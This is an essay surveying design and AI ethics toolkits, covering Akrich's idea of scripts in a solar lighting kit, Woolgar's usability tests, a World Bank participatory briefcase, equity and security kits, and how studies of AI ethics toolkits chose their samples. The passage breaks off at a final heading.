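# Design and ethics toolkits and the work practices they prescribe

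## What a toolkit is and how it can prescribe work

A toolkit is a curated, portable collection of tools, instructions or activities meant for use in many places, such as a first aid kit or a briefcase of picture cards that an aid agency sends out for village meetings. Its makers will never meet most of its users, so they choose the contents by guessing who the users will be, what they already know and how much time they will have. For example, a first aid kit with plasters, a bandage and a printed card of instructions suits a bystander waiting for an ambulance but would be of little use to a surgeon.

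Scholars of design and technology have developed ways to infer such guesses from an object. Most of the ideas come from science and technology studies, which examines how technical things and social arrangements shape each other. They date from the 1980s and 1990s, well before anyone made toolkits for AI ethics, and were first applied to solar lamps, microcomputers and dirt.

An AI ethics toolkit is meant to help people find, discuss or reduce ethical problems in AI systems. These toolkits take different forms. Some are code libraries that a data scientist runs on a trained model to measure, for instance, how often it wrongly turns down loan applicants in each ethnic group. Others are checklists that a product team goes through before a release, with an item on whether anyone has tried the system on the people it will affect. Others are decks of cards. Each card might name a value or an affected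 group, and the players argue over what a proposed system would do to it.

Many toolkits go by other names. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) uses "toolkit" as an analyst's term, applying it even to artifacts whose makers never used the word. That seems right, since a worksheet gives people steps to follow whether it is called a toolkit, a framework or a playbook.

AI ethics toolkits multiplied after companies, governments and professional bodies published many statements of principle in the late 2010s, saying that AI should be fair, transparent, accountable and so on. A principle of fairness doesn't specify which numbers an engineer should compute, or whom to call when the numbers look bad, so attention moved to putting the principles into practice. Technology companies, university researchers and activists all produced resources for that purpose. In 2023, Wong and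 colleagues, who examined 27 toolkits closely, described the toolkit as the dominant form of these resources. A review they cite, by Crockett and colleagues, covered 77 toolkits and found that many lacked instructions or training that would help people adopt them.

### The script in a lighting kit

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich supplied the basic idea in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", a chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers must make assumptions about the world an object will enter in order to decide its features. They assume that its users will have certain skills, motives and tastes, and that other people and things will be on hand, and they build these assumptions into the object. Akrich calls the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out the actors, what they are to do and where they do it.

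Her simpler examples include a two-handled hoe from Angola, which fits a woman working with a child on her back, and a digging stake whose form implies two users, because only two people together can drive its single point into the ground. Her main case, which is harder to interpret, is a photoelectric lighting kit that a French government agency had developed for less developed countries. Its parts turn sunlight into electric light.

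The agency wanted to promote new energy sources and help French makers of solar cells create a market, and well-meaning informants had told it that poor countries needed lighting. The manufacturers first described the kit to Akrich as a panel to produce electricity, a battery to store it and a lamp to use it. When she went to Africa and watched people try to live with the kit, she found that several details that had seemed too small to mention determined what a household could do.

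| Part of the kit | Effect on the user | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wires of fixed length | The kit did not adapt to rooms of different sizes | Longer wires would reduce performance |
| Non-standard plugs | Nobody could easily alter or extend the connections | To stop people from interfering with the kit and damaging it |
| Watertight batteries | Replacements were on sale only in the capital, and owners lost control of a familiar object | To keep maintenance problems from shortening the kit's life |
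| Direct current | The installer forbade repairs by local electricians, who knew only alternating current | Conversion would use up a good part of the available power |
| No separate switch | The only switch sat on the lamp itself, usually out of reach | A switch in the circuit might let people into the system |

The batteries were unfamiliar versions of a familiar object. People in these places were used to topping up batteries, and their first question was often when to add the water. The right fluorescent tubes were available only in the capital. If something broke down, people could turn to the installer, who promised to visit twice a year.

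Each of these choices made sense by the designers' own criteria, and Akrich says that nobody set out to exclude anyone. The choices followed from who the customer was. In *Comment décrire les objets techniques*, an earlier French article on the same kit, Akrich (1987) names the agency as the AFME and points out that the manufacturers' client was the agency, not the household with the lamp. The agency was giving the kits to foreign governments. The makers had to satisfy the agency, and the agency had to satisfy the governments, that the kit would work whatever anyone did to it. The surest way to do that was to prevent anyone from altering it. The design therefore assumed a docile user and left no role for the electricians and shopkeepers who would normally keep a technology working.

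This case offers two lessons for reading toolkits. First, a restriction may be a sensible response to someone other than the user, and need not be a sign of bad faith or carelessness. Second, a script may be hard to read from a desk. Akrich reports that before she left Paris, the plugs and the direct current had not struck her as important. She noticed them only when actual users had trouble with them, and she concludes that the analyst has to go back and forth between the user the designer imagined and the real one.

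Scripts also make new activities possible. In rural Senegal, Akrich found youth groups that had received small petrol generators from the administration. The fuel tank separated the cost of running the machine from the cost of buying it, which the administration had paid, so a group could lend the generator to members or rent it to other villagers, and whoever used it bought the fuel. The metal frame made it portable, so carrying it became a paid job. Nobody had designed the generator for Senegalese youth groups, but it fitted into village life far better than a kit French engineers had designed specially for poor countries.

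### Configuring the user

Akrich inferred the designers' assumptions from the finished object, but the British sociologist Steve Woolgar watched a company form such assumptions. He spent eighteen months at a firm that made microcomputers, mainly for education, working as an assistant on the team managing a new range of machines. He published the results as "Configuring the User" in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). In his usage, a firm configures its users by defining who they are and setting constraints on what they are likely to do.

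Nobody at the firm had a clear definition of the user. A technical writer asked the marketing department about the target market, expecting at least a list, but there was none. A long-serving member of technical support told him that engineers typically knew nothing about users, citing their plan to have teachers type in a long line of meaningless characters to set up the machine. Engineers doubted that users should decide much, since users could only ask for combinations of what was already on sale. When Woolgar volunteered to play the naive user in a test, a colleague rebuked him, saying that nobody in the company could see things as a user does.

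The firm still went ahead with the tests, but secrecy meant it could not use students from the local polytechnic. Its subjects were instead two night-shift workers from manufacturing, the head of the section that ran the tests, a psychologist working temporarily for the company, a technical writer and, eventually, Woolgar. The testers set up the machine in the sitting room of a Victorian terrace house, with coffee cups and a television to make the setting more natural and a video camera to record the sessions.

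The test subjects had to act like users, and the testers kept having to tell them how. One tester asked a subject to proceed "as if you were doing it normally". Another told a subject what a buyer would already know about the software on the machine. The testers were therefore partly instructing people in the behavior the tests were meant to discover.

In the episode Woolgar discusses at greatest length, a subject named Ruth had to connect a printer to the new computer. She went back and forth between the booklet and the sockets on the back of the machine, could not find where the plug went, and said she must be "extremely thick". The observers came over one by one to look. The lead they had given her turned out to be for an earlier model, so the task was impossible. Until then everyone, Ruth included, had acted as though her competence was in question.

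A product manager who cannot fill in the training data box on a toolkit's worksheet may conclude that she is bad at ethics, when the worksheet was written for someone with access to the data.

Woolgar's evidence comes from one company, and it bears more on how staff thought about users than on what customers did later. Even inside the firm the tests had modest effects. Nobody wrote up the results in final form, though a technical writer redrew a diagram in the manual after hearing that one subject had trouble with it. Much of the constraint on users came from the machine itself. Labels on the case and on the parts inside warned of electrocution or the loss of the warranty, and one on a replacement disk drive told anyone in doubt to consult the manual or call the company's hotline.

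### What a tool teaches people to notice

The anthropologist Charles Goodwin argues that tools also train attention, which the lighting kit and the usability tests don't bring out. *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) defines its title term as "socially organized ways of seeing and understanding events" that answer to the interests of a particular group. At a field school for young archaeologists, Goodwin watched students fill in a form describing the dirt they dug up. To record its colour, they took a sample on a trowel, squirted it with water and held it under the holes in a Munsell chart, a standard book of colour patches. Dirt lacks the patches' gloss, many samples fall between two patches, and two students looking at the same dirt could disagree. The completed form shows none of this doubt. The form also narrows what the students look for, from everything they might see in a patch of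 earth to one exact colour. Goodwin observes that forms let a senior investigator put his or her own distinctions into the work of the people who code the data. Wong and colleagues apply the idea to AI practitioners. A data scientist who uses a library that reports error rates by group learns to look for gaps between groups, and may get very good at seeing them without ever asking whether the lender should be using a model at all.

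In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), whose title Wong and colleagues adapt, the political scientist James C. Scott uses "legibility" for what officials gain when they simplify local practice so that they can count, compare and manage it from far away. One of his cases is German scientific forestry. Foresters in the late eighteenth century cared about timber revenue, and they replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, which a clerk could tabulate. The first generation of trees did well, but yields fell in the second because the simplification had removed things the forest needed and the tables did not list. A toolkit needs some of this simplification to be usable in more than one place. The anthropologist Christopher Kelty, in an essay in *Limn* on a kit for village development, calls a toolkit "a device for decontextualizing", meaning that its makers strip local detail from a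 practice so that others can use it elsewhere. In AI ethics, the legible result may be a score or a completed form, which a manager can compare across twenty teams without knowing what any of them argued about.

### What a script cannot settle

People can ignore a script, adapt it or work around it. This is the main reservation about the approach, and its founders stated it themselves. Akrich allows that users may define roles quite different from those the designer had in mind, or that nobody will take on any role at all. Woolgar grants that configuring users never guarantees against uninvited uses, and reports that company staff liked to trade "atrocity stories" about customers who had found such uses.

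Akrich again provides the best illustration. Solar installations of this kind usually had a control device to protect the battery. It cut off the household's current when the charge fell too low and restored it once the battery had recharged sufficiently. The designers chose this device over a meter that would have let people plan their own consumption, because they did not trust users to put the needs of the battery before their own wishes. A bigger system would have cost too much. In French Polynesia the current kept going off while people were watching television, and each time they telephoned the electrician. He grew tired of evening repairs and wired a fused circuit in parallel with the control device, so that customers could bypass it themselves and call him the next morning. Even someone who understood the control device perfectly would have predicted households that had learned to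 ration their electricity, but the actual households bypassed it to finish watching their programmes.

*Reconfiguring the user*, a later ethnographic study of a software method that involves users heavily throughout development, argues that what users make of a technology matters as well as what its producers put into it. It also argues that designers are themselves configured by their users and their own organizations. The AFME's hold over the makers of the lighting kit fits this second claim well. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams start from Woolgar's paper and argue that the field should pay more attention to method. They want researchers, who have tended to rely on a single "snap shot", to link a series of studies together.

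A close reading of an AI ethics toolkit is good evidence of what its authors ask people to do, but weak evidence of what anyone does. Learning that takes interviews, observation or records from the places where people use the toolkit. The reading is still worth doing first, because without it an observer can't tell when people depart from the script. The reading comes down to three questions.

1. Who is the imagined user? This is the person the toolkit presupposes, and the skills, authority, time and access that its instructions require give a fairly exact description. The lighting kit presupposed someone who would switch on a lamp and touch nothing else.

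2. What routine do the authors prescribe? A routine here means the sequence of steps, together with the roles, the outputs and the points at which people may stop. On a pre-release checklist the stopping point deserves a careful look, since the authors may or may not have said what happens when the answer to a line is no.

3. What site of use do they assume? The site is the workplace, the team and the stage of a project where the toolkit is supposed to apply. A code library that needs a trained model and a table of applicants by ethnic group already assumes an organization that has collected such data, and a project far enough along to have a model to test.

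## What studies of design, aid and security kits found

Aid workers, programmers and security trainers had toolkits before anyone made one for AI ethics. Researchers have asked who is supposed to use those older kits, what that person has to do and where. The researchers mostly studied the kits themselves and seldom watched anyone use them.

### A briefcase for village meetings

*The Participatory Development Toolkit* (Kelty 2017) describes a kit that the World Bank and the United Nations Development Program (UNDP) funded in 1994, and traces where its ideas came from. The kit is a briefcase measuring 33 by 26 centimeters, with a cloth cover and a leather handle, and it holds 221 activity cards, 65 pictures, 11 charts and a guidebook. Two development professionals, Deepa Narayan and Lyra Srinivasan, were its main authors, and a design firm in New Delhi produced it.

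The materials come in 25 numbered envelopes. The lid folds back to make a stand, and the person running the meeting pulls a colored tab to bring the next set forward. The kit includes puppets, a version of snakes and ladders, charts about repairing water pumps, and many variations on a now-and-later game that pairs pictures of a dirty, poor or violent present with pictures of a cleaner and wealthier future. The activities are meant to get villagers talking about their own problems and arguing about what to do. Many come from Srinivasan's SARAR training method, and others from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. The rules for showing the pictures closely follow the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that teachers should let poor people work out their own interpretations rather than steer them toward one.

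Kelty sees a conundrum in packaging participatory development as a kit, because the approach began as a protest against uniform solutions. Its advocates held that each village has its own needs and that residents should diagnose the problems and plan the remedies. The kit spreads identical copies of a method meant to differ from place to place.

Narayan and Srinivasan warned throughout the guidebook that the kit does not stand alone. They said that facilitators should adapt the pictures and games, should not use them to extract information from people, and should be ready to hand over control of the kit, which they did not consider essential. These are unusual instructions for a product, and most of them require a particular kind of facilitator. Someone who can't adapt the cards, or can't tell a real discussion from a polite one, will get little out of them.

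Kelty calls the kit "quasi-algorithmic" because it has steps, like a recipe, but needs a skilled facilitator to carry them out and participants who become a group only when the facilitator calls them together.

By 2001 participation had its own critics, and a book edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari called it a new tyranny. The critics argued that agencies had turned participation into routine, that some recipients had become professional participants, and that the approach rested on a myth of the united village. It also wasn't clear that participation reduced poverty better than other kinds of aid. Participation had begun as radical politics, with talk of class and of who defines the problem. Frances Cleaver, one of the critics, objected to kits in particular. In a passage Kelty quotes, she charges that participation had become "a managerial exercise based on 'toolboxes' of procedures and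 techniques".

Robert Chambers, the development scholar most closely associated with participatory methods in the 1980s, held a much more hopeful view of tools. A former colonial administrator in Kenya, he thought the main obstacle was the development professional. Experts saw only the villages beside good roads, a habit he called "tarmac blindness", and relied too heavily on surveys. He proposed a loose collection of simple methods, including walking around and talking to people, which professionals should mix and improvise with. The methods were meant partly to teach the professionals to see what was in front of them. On this view, whether a tool does good depends on who introduces it and to whom.

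The two positions are closer than they look. Both imply that the result depends on the person holding the kit. Chambers thought that professionals could remake themselves, whereas Cleaver was describing what institutions do with a method once they adopt it. The kit carried the insignia of the World Bank and UNDP, and the same games turn up in the Bank's *Participation Sourcebook* of 1996. Kelty finds no clear sign that anyone had to use the kit, but he argues that this kind of backing turned the techniques into an authorized and more or less bureaucratic form of practice. An agency can print another thousand briefcases far more easily than it can train another thousand good facilitators, and that matters more than whether tools are neutral.​​​​​​​

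Kelty could not establish how often anyone used the briefcase itself, so its results can't decide the argument.

### Making one way of working the easy one

In human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and invents new ways to use them, a toolkit is usually software for building other software. In *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research*, Ledo, Houben and colleagues reviewed 68 papers that presented such toolkits. They define a toolkit as a set of building blocks that users can rearrange, with a workflow that offers "a path of least resistance". For example, a programmer could write a menu from scratch, but adding the toolkit's menu takes a minute. Most programmers will use the ready-made one, so their menus will look and behave alike. They can still write their own, but the toolkit shapes their work about as firmly as the short wires did in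 Akrich's lighting kit.

Ledo and colleagues count this as one of the benefits. Drawing on earlier writers, they list five goals for toolkit builders:

- cutting the time and expertise that a job takes
- creating paths of least resistance, "leading them to right solutions and away from wrong ones"
- letting new groups of people do the work, as when interface builders opened interface design to artists
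- fitting in with the standards and systems that people already use
- making it easy to copy earlier ideas and combine them

That list is reasonable for interfaces, since programmers largely agree on what a wrong solution looks like, such as a menu that doesn't open. An easy path is harder to justify when users are supposed to work out the right answer themselves. If a kit makes one measure of fairness much quicker to compute than the others, most teams will use that measure, and some will never learn that there were others.

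The 68 papers are weaker evidence about users. In 66 of them the researchers demonstrated the toolkit with examples, and in 19 they did nothing else to evaluate it. Ledo and colleagues point out that a demonstration may not show that anyone other than the toolkit's creators can use it. They also warn of the "elastic user", an audience that the creators redefine to fit decisions they have already made. The computer firm Woolgar studied had a similar problem, since it had no list of its target users.

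The media scholar Shannon Mattern makes a broader claim about all kits in her essay "Unboxing the Toolkit". According to Petterson, Cheng and Chandra (2023), in *Playing with Power Tools*, she treats a kit as a script for a particular situation. By choosing the instruments and methods, its creators tell others, from a position of authority, what the right approach is. A kit therefore also defines the problem. Suppose one kit for fairer housing design contains interview guides and another contains a template for paying tenants to sit on the design team. The makers of the first kit think that designers lack information, while the makers of the second think that tenants lack a vote.

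Petterson and colleagues applied this idea to toolkits for equity in design. They found 34 through word of mouth, searches and messages to designers' online groups, and kept the 17 that had several tools, explicit guidance on using them and a focus on design. Two coders sorted the contents into 14 themes. The researchers found that 11 of the 17 closely followed Design Thinking, a five-step process (empathize, define, ideate, prototype and test) that the design firm IDEO and Stanford's d.school popularized. One of the 11, Liberatory Design, originally also copied the d.school's hexagon diagram and color scheme. Its makers replaced "ideate" with "Imagine & Inquire" and added "Notice" and "Reflect". Their 2021 reissue kept the colors but moved away from the hexagons.

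A designer who already knows the five steps can start using such a kit at once, while a tenant or a patient has to learn them first and so meets the designer as a beginner. Petterson and colleagues object to the kits' use of this process because critics blame it for some of the inequity the kits are meant to reduce. Much of the criticism concerns empathy. Ten of the 17 kits ask the user to imagine someone else's life, which a designer can do without speaking to the person. The Model of Care for Co-Design kit follows the other steps closely, but in place of empathy it has the designer set up the conditions for working with people.

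### Whom the kits address

Chivukula, Li and colleagues (2021) did the widest survey of this material in *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods*. They searched the web and academic databases between January and November 2020, starting from Value Sensitive Design, a well-known family of methods. They narrowed an initial 89 items to 63 methods that give designers practical steps, leaving out theories and broad philosophies. They then coded the published description of each method for audience, setting, materials, steps and results.

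Of the 63 methods, 54 were for people working in industry, mostly designers (28 methods) or technologists (17). Two methods were for policy makers and one was for managers. The lack of methods for managers matters because a designer who finds a problem will often need a manager to move a deadline or pay for a fix. Thirteen methods had no stated audience, so the researchers had to infer one.

Of the 63 methods, 28 were published in academic papers, more than in any other kind of venue. Chivukula and colleagues conclude that most of the methods are behind a paywall and out of reach of the practitioners they were written for. Their numbers don't quite support "most", since 28 is 44 percent and many of the other methods are on websites and blogs. Still, a large share of the methods are published where their intended users can't easily get them. Gray, Chivukula and colleagues (2022), in *Scaffolding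 Ethics-Focused Methods for Practice Resonance*, add that practitioners have trouble finding many of these resources, partly because of the language used to present them.

Equity kits mostly address designers, although the people they should benefit usually are not designers. Petterson and colleagues state in one place that all 17 kits address designers and in another that two do not, so the safe figure is 15. Ten kits call for community members to take part, but only three involve them as equal partners. In the Microsoft Inclusive Design Toolkit, designers listen to people whom design usually overlooks and then complete the activities themselves. Eight of the 17 kits were for sale, at $15 to $28, and seven required a name and email address (a few let people choose between the two).

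Petterson and colleagues judge the kits by a standard from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires three things: redistribution of resources, recognition of different cultures as equals, and representation in decisions. Of the ten kits whose main motive was justice, nine attended to representation and three to recognition, but none proposed to redistribute economic resources directly. Some of the shortfall comes from holding a small product, such as a $20 deck of cards, to a theory of a just society. Petterson and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest treating the kits as supplements to a larger effort. Their finding about who runs the activities is stronger, because it doesn't depend on Fraser's theory.

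People other than designers can also end up using a kit addressed to designers. Researchers have used the Envisioning Cards, a deck from the Value Sensitive Design group at the University of Washington, in design sessions with homeless young people.

Security kits, which are collections of advice and software for protecting oneself online, divide their audiences more finely. *Security Toolkits Database*, by Nick Merrill, James Pierce and colleagues, is a public list of these kits that accepts submissions. It includes HeartMob, a service for people facing online harassment, and a guide to best practices from the research institute Data & Society. A companion study that Pierce, Sarah Fox, Merrill and Richmond Wong published in 2018 centers on "differential vulnerabilities", meaning that different groups face different kinds and degrees of risk. Someone hiding from a violent former partner who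 knows her passwords needs different advice from an office worker worried about fraudulent emails, and a kit for the average user may not include it. Wong is also the lead author of the later study of 27 AI ethics toolkits.

### Where in a project the kits apply

Chivukula and colleagues also sorted their 63 methods by the project stage at which a designer might use them. Many suit more than one stage.

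| Stage of the project | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | 9 | Ethical Contract: a team divides up its ethical responsibilities and signs a document |
| Research and framing the problem | 40 | Adversary Personas: a team uses cards to list people who might attack or abuse the product |
| Concepts and early prototypes | 27 | Design for Social Accessibility cards: designers work from real-life scenarios involving deaf and hard-of-hearing users |
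| Evaluation and refinement | 34 | Ethics and Inclusion Framework: a team calculates how inclusive its product is |
| Launch and monitoring | 7 | Monitoring Checklist: a team checks on a product after releasing it |

Few of the methods serve the planning stage, when a company can still decide against a project cheaply, or the period after launch, when it can see who the product has hurt. Most serve the middle, when a team has already decided to build something and is working out what. The materials the methods require fit this pattern. In 23 of the 63 methods, the main thing a user must bring is an existing design, product or service. Only one, the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, needs nothing to start with, because its players draw cards to make up the problem.

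The methods mostly produce material for thought. Chivukula and colleagues found that 23 methods yield "opportunities", which include both risks and design possibilities. Another 20 yield a set of values, 17 yield concepts and 16 yield some kind of evaluation. Four yield next steps or a plan of action, and two focus on building consensus. A team could therefore complete almost any of these methods properly and still not agree on what to do next. That isn't necessarily a defect, since some methods are meant only for brainstorming, but anyone who wants a decision has to reach it another way.

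The makers of equity kits also seldom tell users how much time and effort the work will take. Petterson and colleagues found that five of 17 kits require a relationship with the community concerned, and that the makers of four explicitly ask for a long-term commitment. The coders had at first marked nearly every kit as requiring commitment, because the projects would obviously take a great deal of time. After discussion, they counted only the kits whose makers asked for it outright and gave clear steps for investing the time and effort. The drop from nearly all the kits to four suggests that most makers left much of this work unmentioned.

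The kits' makers may have had a reason to keep quiet. Petterson and colleagues suggest that simplicity makes equity work less daunting to designers and to companies worried about expense. The makers of six kits also argue that equity is good business. Those behind the Cambridge Inclusive Design Toolkit, for example, warn that bad design can damage a brand, and mention the growing number of older customers with pensions to spend. Four of the six kits came from universities and two from industry. Academics seem to believe, perhaps more firmly than designers in companies do, that companies need to hear about profit, but six kits are weak evidence.

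All these counts come from published descriptions, as Chivukula and colleagues acknowledge about their own, so they don't show what happens when people use the methods. A method that prescribes no next steps may still lead to a decision if the right manager is present, and one with a detailed plan of action may go unused.

### What carries over to AI ethics toolkits

Ethics toolkits are portable too, so they also face Kelty's conundrum. Whether a lender treats applicants fairly depends on the local law, who has been refused credit in the past and what other lenders are nearby. A worksheet for lenders everywhere has to leave out these details and rely on someone to add them back.

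AI ethics toolkits need a skilled user as much as the briefcase did. A library that measures bias will compare whichever groups it is given, but a person has to choose the groups and decide whether a gap matters. A deck of cards needs someone who can keep a discussion going when the head of product is impatient to finish. Narayan and Srinivasan spelled out in their guidebook what they expected of the facilitator, but many of the AI ethics toolkits that Crockett and colleagues reviewed came without instructions or training.

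A kit also takes on the authority of the institution behind it. Games that looked like play when one consultant brought them to a village became recognized procedure under the World Bank's name. A checklist from a large technology company or a professional body can gain standing in the same way, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

Many AI ethics toolkits are code, which is their biggest difference from the kits in these studies. Chivukula and colleagues excluded software packages that test for bias, such as AI Fairness 360, because other researchers had already analyzed them. Their figures on audiences and stages therefore describe cards, worksheets and guidebooks, and shouldn't be applied to code libraries without a new count. Ledo and colleagues' work is the better guide to code libraries. Kelty remarks that in the briefcase kit the development worker takes the place of the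 computer, running the program and recording the data. With a code library the computer runs the steps, so people have to exercise judgment beforehand, when they set the groups and the threshold, or afterwards, when they interpret the number.

Code can also run inside a production pipeline, the partly automated sequence in which a company trains, tests and releases its models. A kit in a briefcase is used only if somebody opens it, and on a busy day it is easiest to leave it on the shelf. A bias test in the pipeline runs on every new version of the lender's model unless an engineer deliberately skips it. This makes testing considerably more reliable, but the test can keep passing for years with a threshold that one engineer picked in an afternoon, without any meeting where a colleague might ask why.

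Technology companies that produce AI ethics toolkits often employ the people who use them. This isn't entirely new, since the 63 methods include an ethics assessment from Spotify's own design team. A designer who finds an outsider's kit online has to ask for time to use it, and her manager can refuse. An employer can provide the time, make its kit compulsory and tie it to the release process. The employer also chooses the questions. A bank's internal worksheet will probably include a question about whether the loan model treats applicants consistently, but is unlikely to include one about whether the bank should be making that kind of loan.

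## Choosing which toolkits to examine

There are too many AI ethics toolkits to read them all closely, so researchers have to select some, and their selection limits what they can find. Wong and colleagues collected their toolkits in May and June 2021 and recorded their method, including how many toolkits they excluded for each reason.

They followed the references in recent research papers that survey such toolkits. They also searched Google as they imagined a practitioner looking for help would, using five phrases: "AI ethics toolkit", "AI values toolkit", "AI fairness toolkit", "ethics design toolkit" and "values design toolkit". After excluding ethical oaths and lists of other people's toolkits, they had 57 candidates.

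To remain in the sample, a toolkit had to address someone involved in designing, deploying or using AI systems, offer guidance that person could act on, and show some sign of use. These criteria excluded 30 toolkits.

| Reason for dropping the toolkit | Number |
|---|---|
| Little sign of use | 7 |
| Not about AI systems | 5 |
| Mainly informational or advocacy material | 5 |
| Made for classrooms | 4 |
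| Too little of it accessible, for example because of a paywall | 4 |
| Professional education | 2 |
| Primarily an academic research paper | 2 |
| Not in English | 1 |

Some of these decisions were close. Value Cards, a kit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, was excluded as classroom material, while a kit for community campaigners was included. Several of the included toolkits are about "algorithms" or "design" and not specifically AI, but they were kept because a practitioner searching for help would probably have come across them.

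When the authors disagreed about whether to include a toolkit, they favored variety, so one that closely resembled a toolkit already in the set was less likely to be included. This preference presumably affected some decisions, but readers can't tell which, because the eight reasons account for all 30 exclusions. The authors also did not try to build a statistically representative sample, so their counts describe these 27 toolkits, not AI ethics toolkits in general.

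### The 27 that remained

Technology companies were involved in 16 of the 27 toolkits, and 11 contain open-source code. Eight toolkits, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, fit both descriptions, and another eight fit neither.

The other counts also overlap, because a toolkit can have several kinds of author and take several forms. Universities helped make six toolkits and non-profit organizations helped make six, some of them the same. Open-source communities and design agencies account for two each, a government agency helped with one, and a single tech worker made one. With the 16 from companies, these counts add up to 34 because six toolkits have more than one kind of author. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is counted three times, since a university center, the City and County of San Francisco and a non-profit group all worked on it. The 12 toolkits that include documentation are the 11 open-source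 ones plus Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, whose code is proprietary. The sample therefore has 12 toolkits built on code libraries or similar programs, not the 23 that adding the two counts would give.

### Four questions and three readers

The authors first labeled each toolkit by its source, audience, stated goal and any references to the stages of building a machine learning model. They then read more freely, noting possible themes, and settled on four questions to ask of every toolkit:

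1. What language do its makers use for values and ethics?
2. What do they write about its users and about other people with a stake in the AI system?
3. What work would someone have to do to follow the guidance?
4. What do they write about the organization where that person works?

The last three correspond closely to the imagined user, the prescribed routine and the site of use. The question about language is a useful addition because the wording of a problem affects who feels responsible for it.

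Each author took a third of the toolkits, picked out passages that answered the questions and posted them as sticky notes on an online whiteboard. All three then sorted the notes into clusters, which became the findings. In the toolkits' language, they distinguished three ways to motivate ethics work: harm to people, risk to the organization, and opportunity. The makers of Fairlearn, a code library that began at Microsoft, define unfairness by the harm it does to people. The makers of the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit offer governments a way to manage risk, and the software company integrate.ai promises "quick business wins". The three also found that almost none of the makers discuss philosophical theories of ethics.

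Only one author read each toolkit closely in this round, and the team reports no measure of how far different readers would have agreed. A quotation is enough to show that a toolkit contains something, so relying on one reader matters more for claims that something is missing, since that reader may have overlooked a page.

The authors also expected to find a gap, because their earlier research had made them familiar with the difference between what companies say about ethics and what they do. They acknowledge that this shaped their questions. They reported a mismatch between the work that toolkits call for and the help that toolkits give with it. The mismatch may well be real, but a researcher with a different background, such as software testing, might have emphasized something else.

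### What the rules favored

Dropping toolkits with little sign of use is reasonable, since an unused toolkit doesn't shape anyone's work. Wong and colleagues couldn't measure use directly, so they looked at whether practitioners had put a toolkit on their own lists of resources, how high it ranked in search results and, for open-source code, whether other people used it or contributed to it. Michael Madaio, who was at Microsoft Research, also knew something about what industry teams were using.

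Large companies do well on all of these signs. A worksheet that a housing charity emails to its partners may get plenty of use without appearing in a search. Seven of the 27 toolkits have authors at Microsoft, Google made three, and IBM, Amazon and LinkedIn made one each, so five firms account for nearly half the sample. The signs don't separate popular toolkits from well-publicized ones, though these firms may make the toolkits that people use most.

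All five search phrases included the word "toolkit", although the study also kept items that went by other names, such as Google's Model Cards, which are short reports on how a model performs. The searches were less likely to find impact assessments or sets of contract clauses. The study also excluded six toolkits meant for classrooms or professional education, so the sample provides little evidence about how well AI ethics toolkits teach.

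### Other studies, other rules

Other studies drew their samples for different purposes. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2022) compared AI ethics tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Crockett, Colyer and colleagues, 2021) looked for toolkits that firms with fewer than 250 employees could use. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to match each tool to a job and a project stage.

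| Study | Where they looked | What they kept | What a tool needed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Google and research papers, May–June 2021 | 27 of 57 candidates | Guidance to act on and some sign of use | Classroom, paywalled and little-used kits |
| Ayling and Chapman | Web, citations, news and social media, May 2019–December 2020 | 39 of 169 documents | A practical tool from an organization or a peer-reviewed publication | Principles without a tool, legislation |
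| Crockett and colleagues | Google, Google Scholar and Scopus, 2017 to 5 July 2021 | 77 toolkits | Methods or instructions for ethical use of data or AI | Legal frameworks, opinion articles, speeches |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Google Scholar, Scopus and five earlier reviews | 226 tools | A concrete method and a clear role or project stage | Vague audiences, tools for governments, very narrow tools |

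Ayling and Chapman accepted contracts, registers and standards, and their sample is much more focused on government. Public bodies helped produce eight of their 39 tools, compared with one of the 27 in Wong and colleagues' study. Their sample includes standard contract clauses for municipalities that buy algorithmic systems, and only four of its tools are technical ones for checking data or models. Only six titles appear in both samples. A reader could therefore conclude that AI ethics toolkits are mostly software or mostly paperwork, depending on which sample they read.

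Crockett and colleagues finished their search within days of Wong and colleagues, so the difference between their 77 toolkits and Wong and colleagues' 27 comes mostly from the selection rules. Crockett and colleagues didn't require signs that a toolkit was in use. They also kept a law firm's page of overviews and news summaries on AI regulation, though they ranked it near the bottom. Wong and colleagues would probably have dropped it as informational.

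The two research teams also counted toolkits differently. Crockett and colleagues gave their top rank to a Microsoft toolkit with three elements: Judgment Call, a game in which players write imaginary product reviews; Harms Modeling; and Community Jury, a meeting between a product team and people with a stake in the product. Wong and colleagues treated these as three separate toolkits. If they had counted them as one, Microsoft would have five toolkits in a sample of 25. The shares would barely change, but the interpretation would, because a product team has a next step after the game only if it gets the game as part of a set.

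Crockett and colleagues had two experts independently score each toolkit from 0 to 2 on 33 criteria. The experts agreed on 72 percent of the first-round scores. In another 18 percent, one saw no support for a criterion where the other saw at least some, and a third expert then scored the toolkits concerned. Even experts with a fixed list of criteria can disagree about whether a toolkit supports one at all, which is a good reason to have two people read each toolkit.

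Kuehnert and colleagues' selection rules suit their purpose but would be a poor choice for studying imagined users. They excluded tools for vague audiences such as "AI practitioners" unless they could work out a role or stage. Wong and colleagues kept a Google library addressed to "Teams" and an Amazon product addressed to "AWS customers", and an analyst can still work out the imagined user of each from its instructions.

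All four studies were limited to English. Wong and colleagues excluded only one toolkit because of its language, but they had searched in English, so that number doesn't indicate how many they missed. Of Crockett and colleagues' 77 toolkits, 51 percent came from the United States and 23 percent from the United Kingdom. This skew also affects the content of the toolkits examined. Audit-AI, a library for testing hiring tools, bases its standard of fairness on US employment guidelines, and an employer in Brazil or India might need a different one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they may overlook other traditions because they work within Western debates, and mention Indigenous ideas of "making kin" with machines.

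### What a sample drawn in 2026 would add

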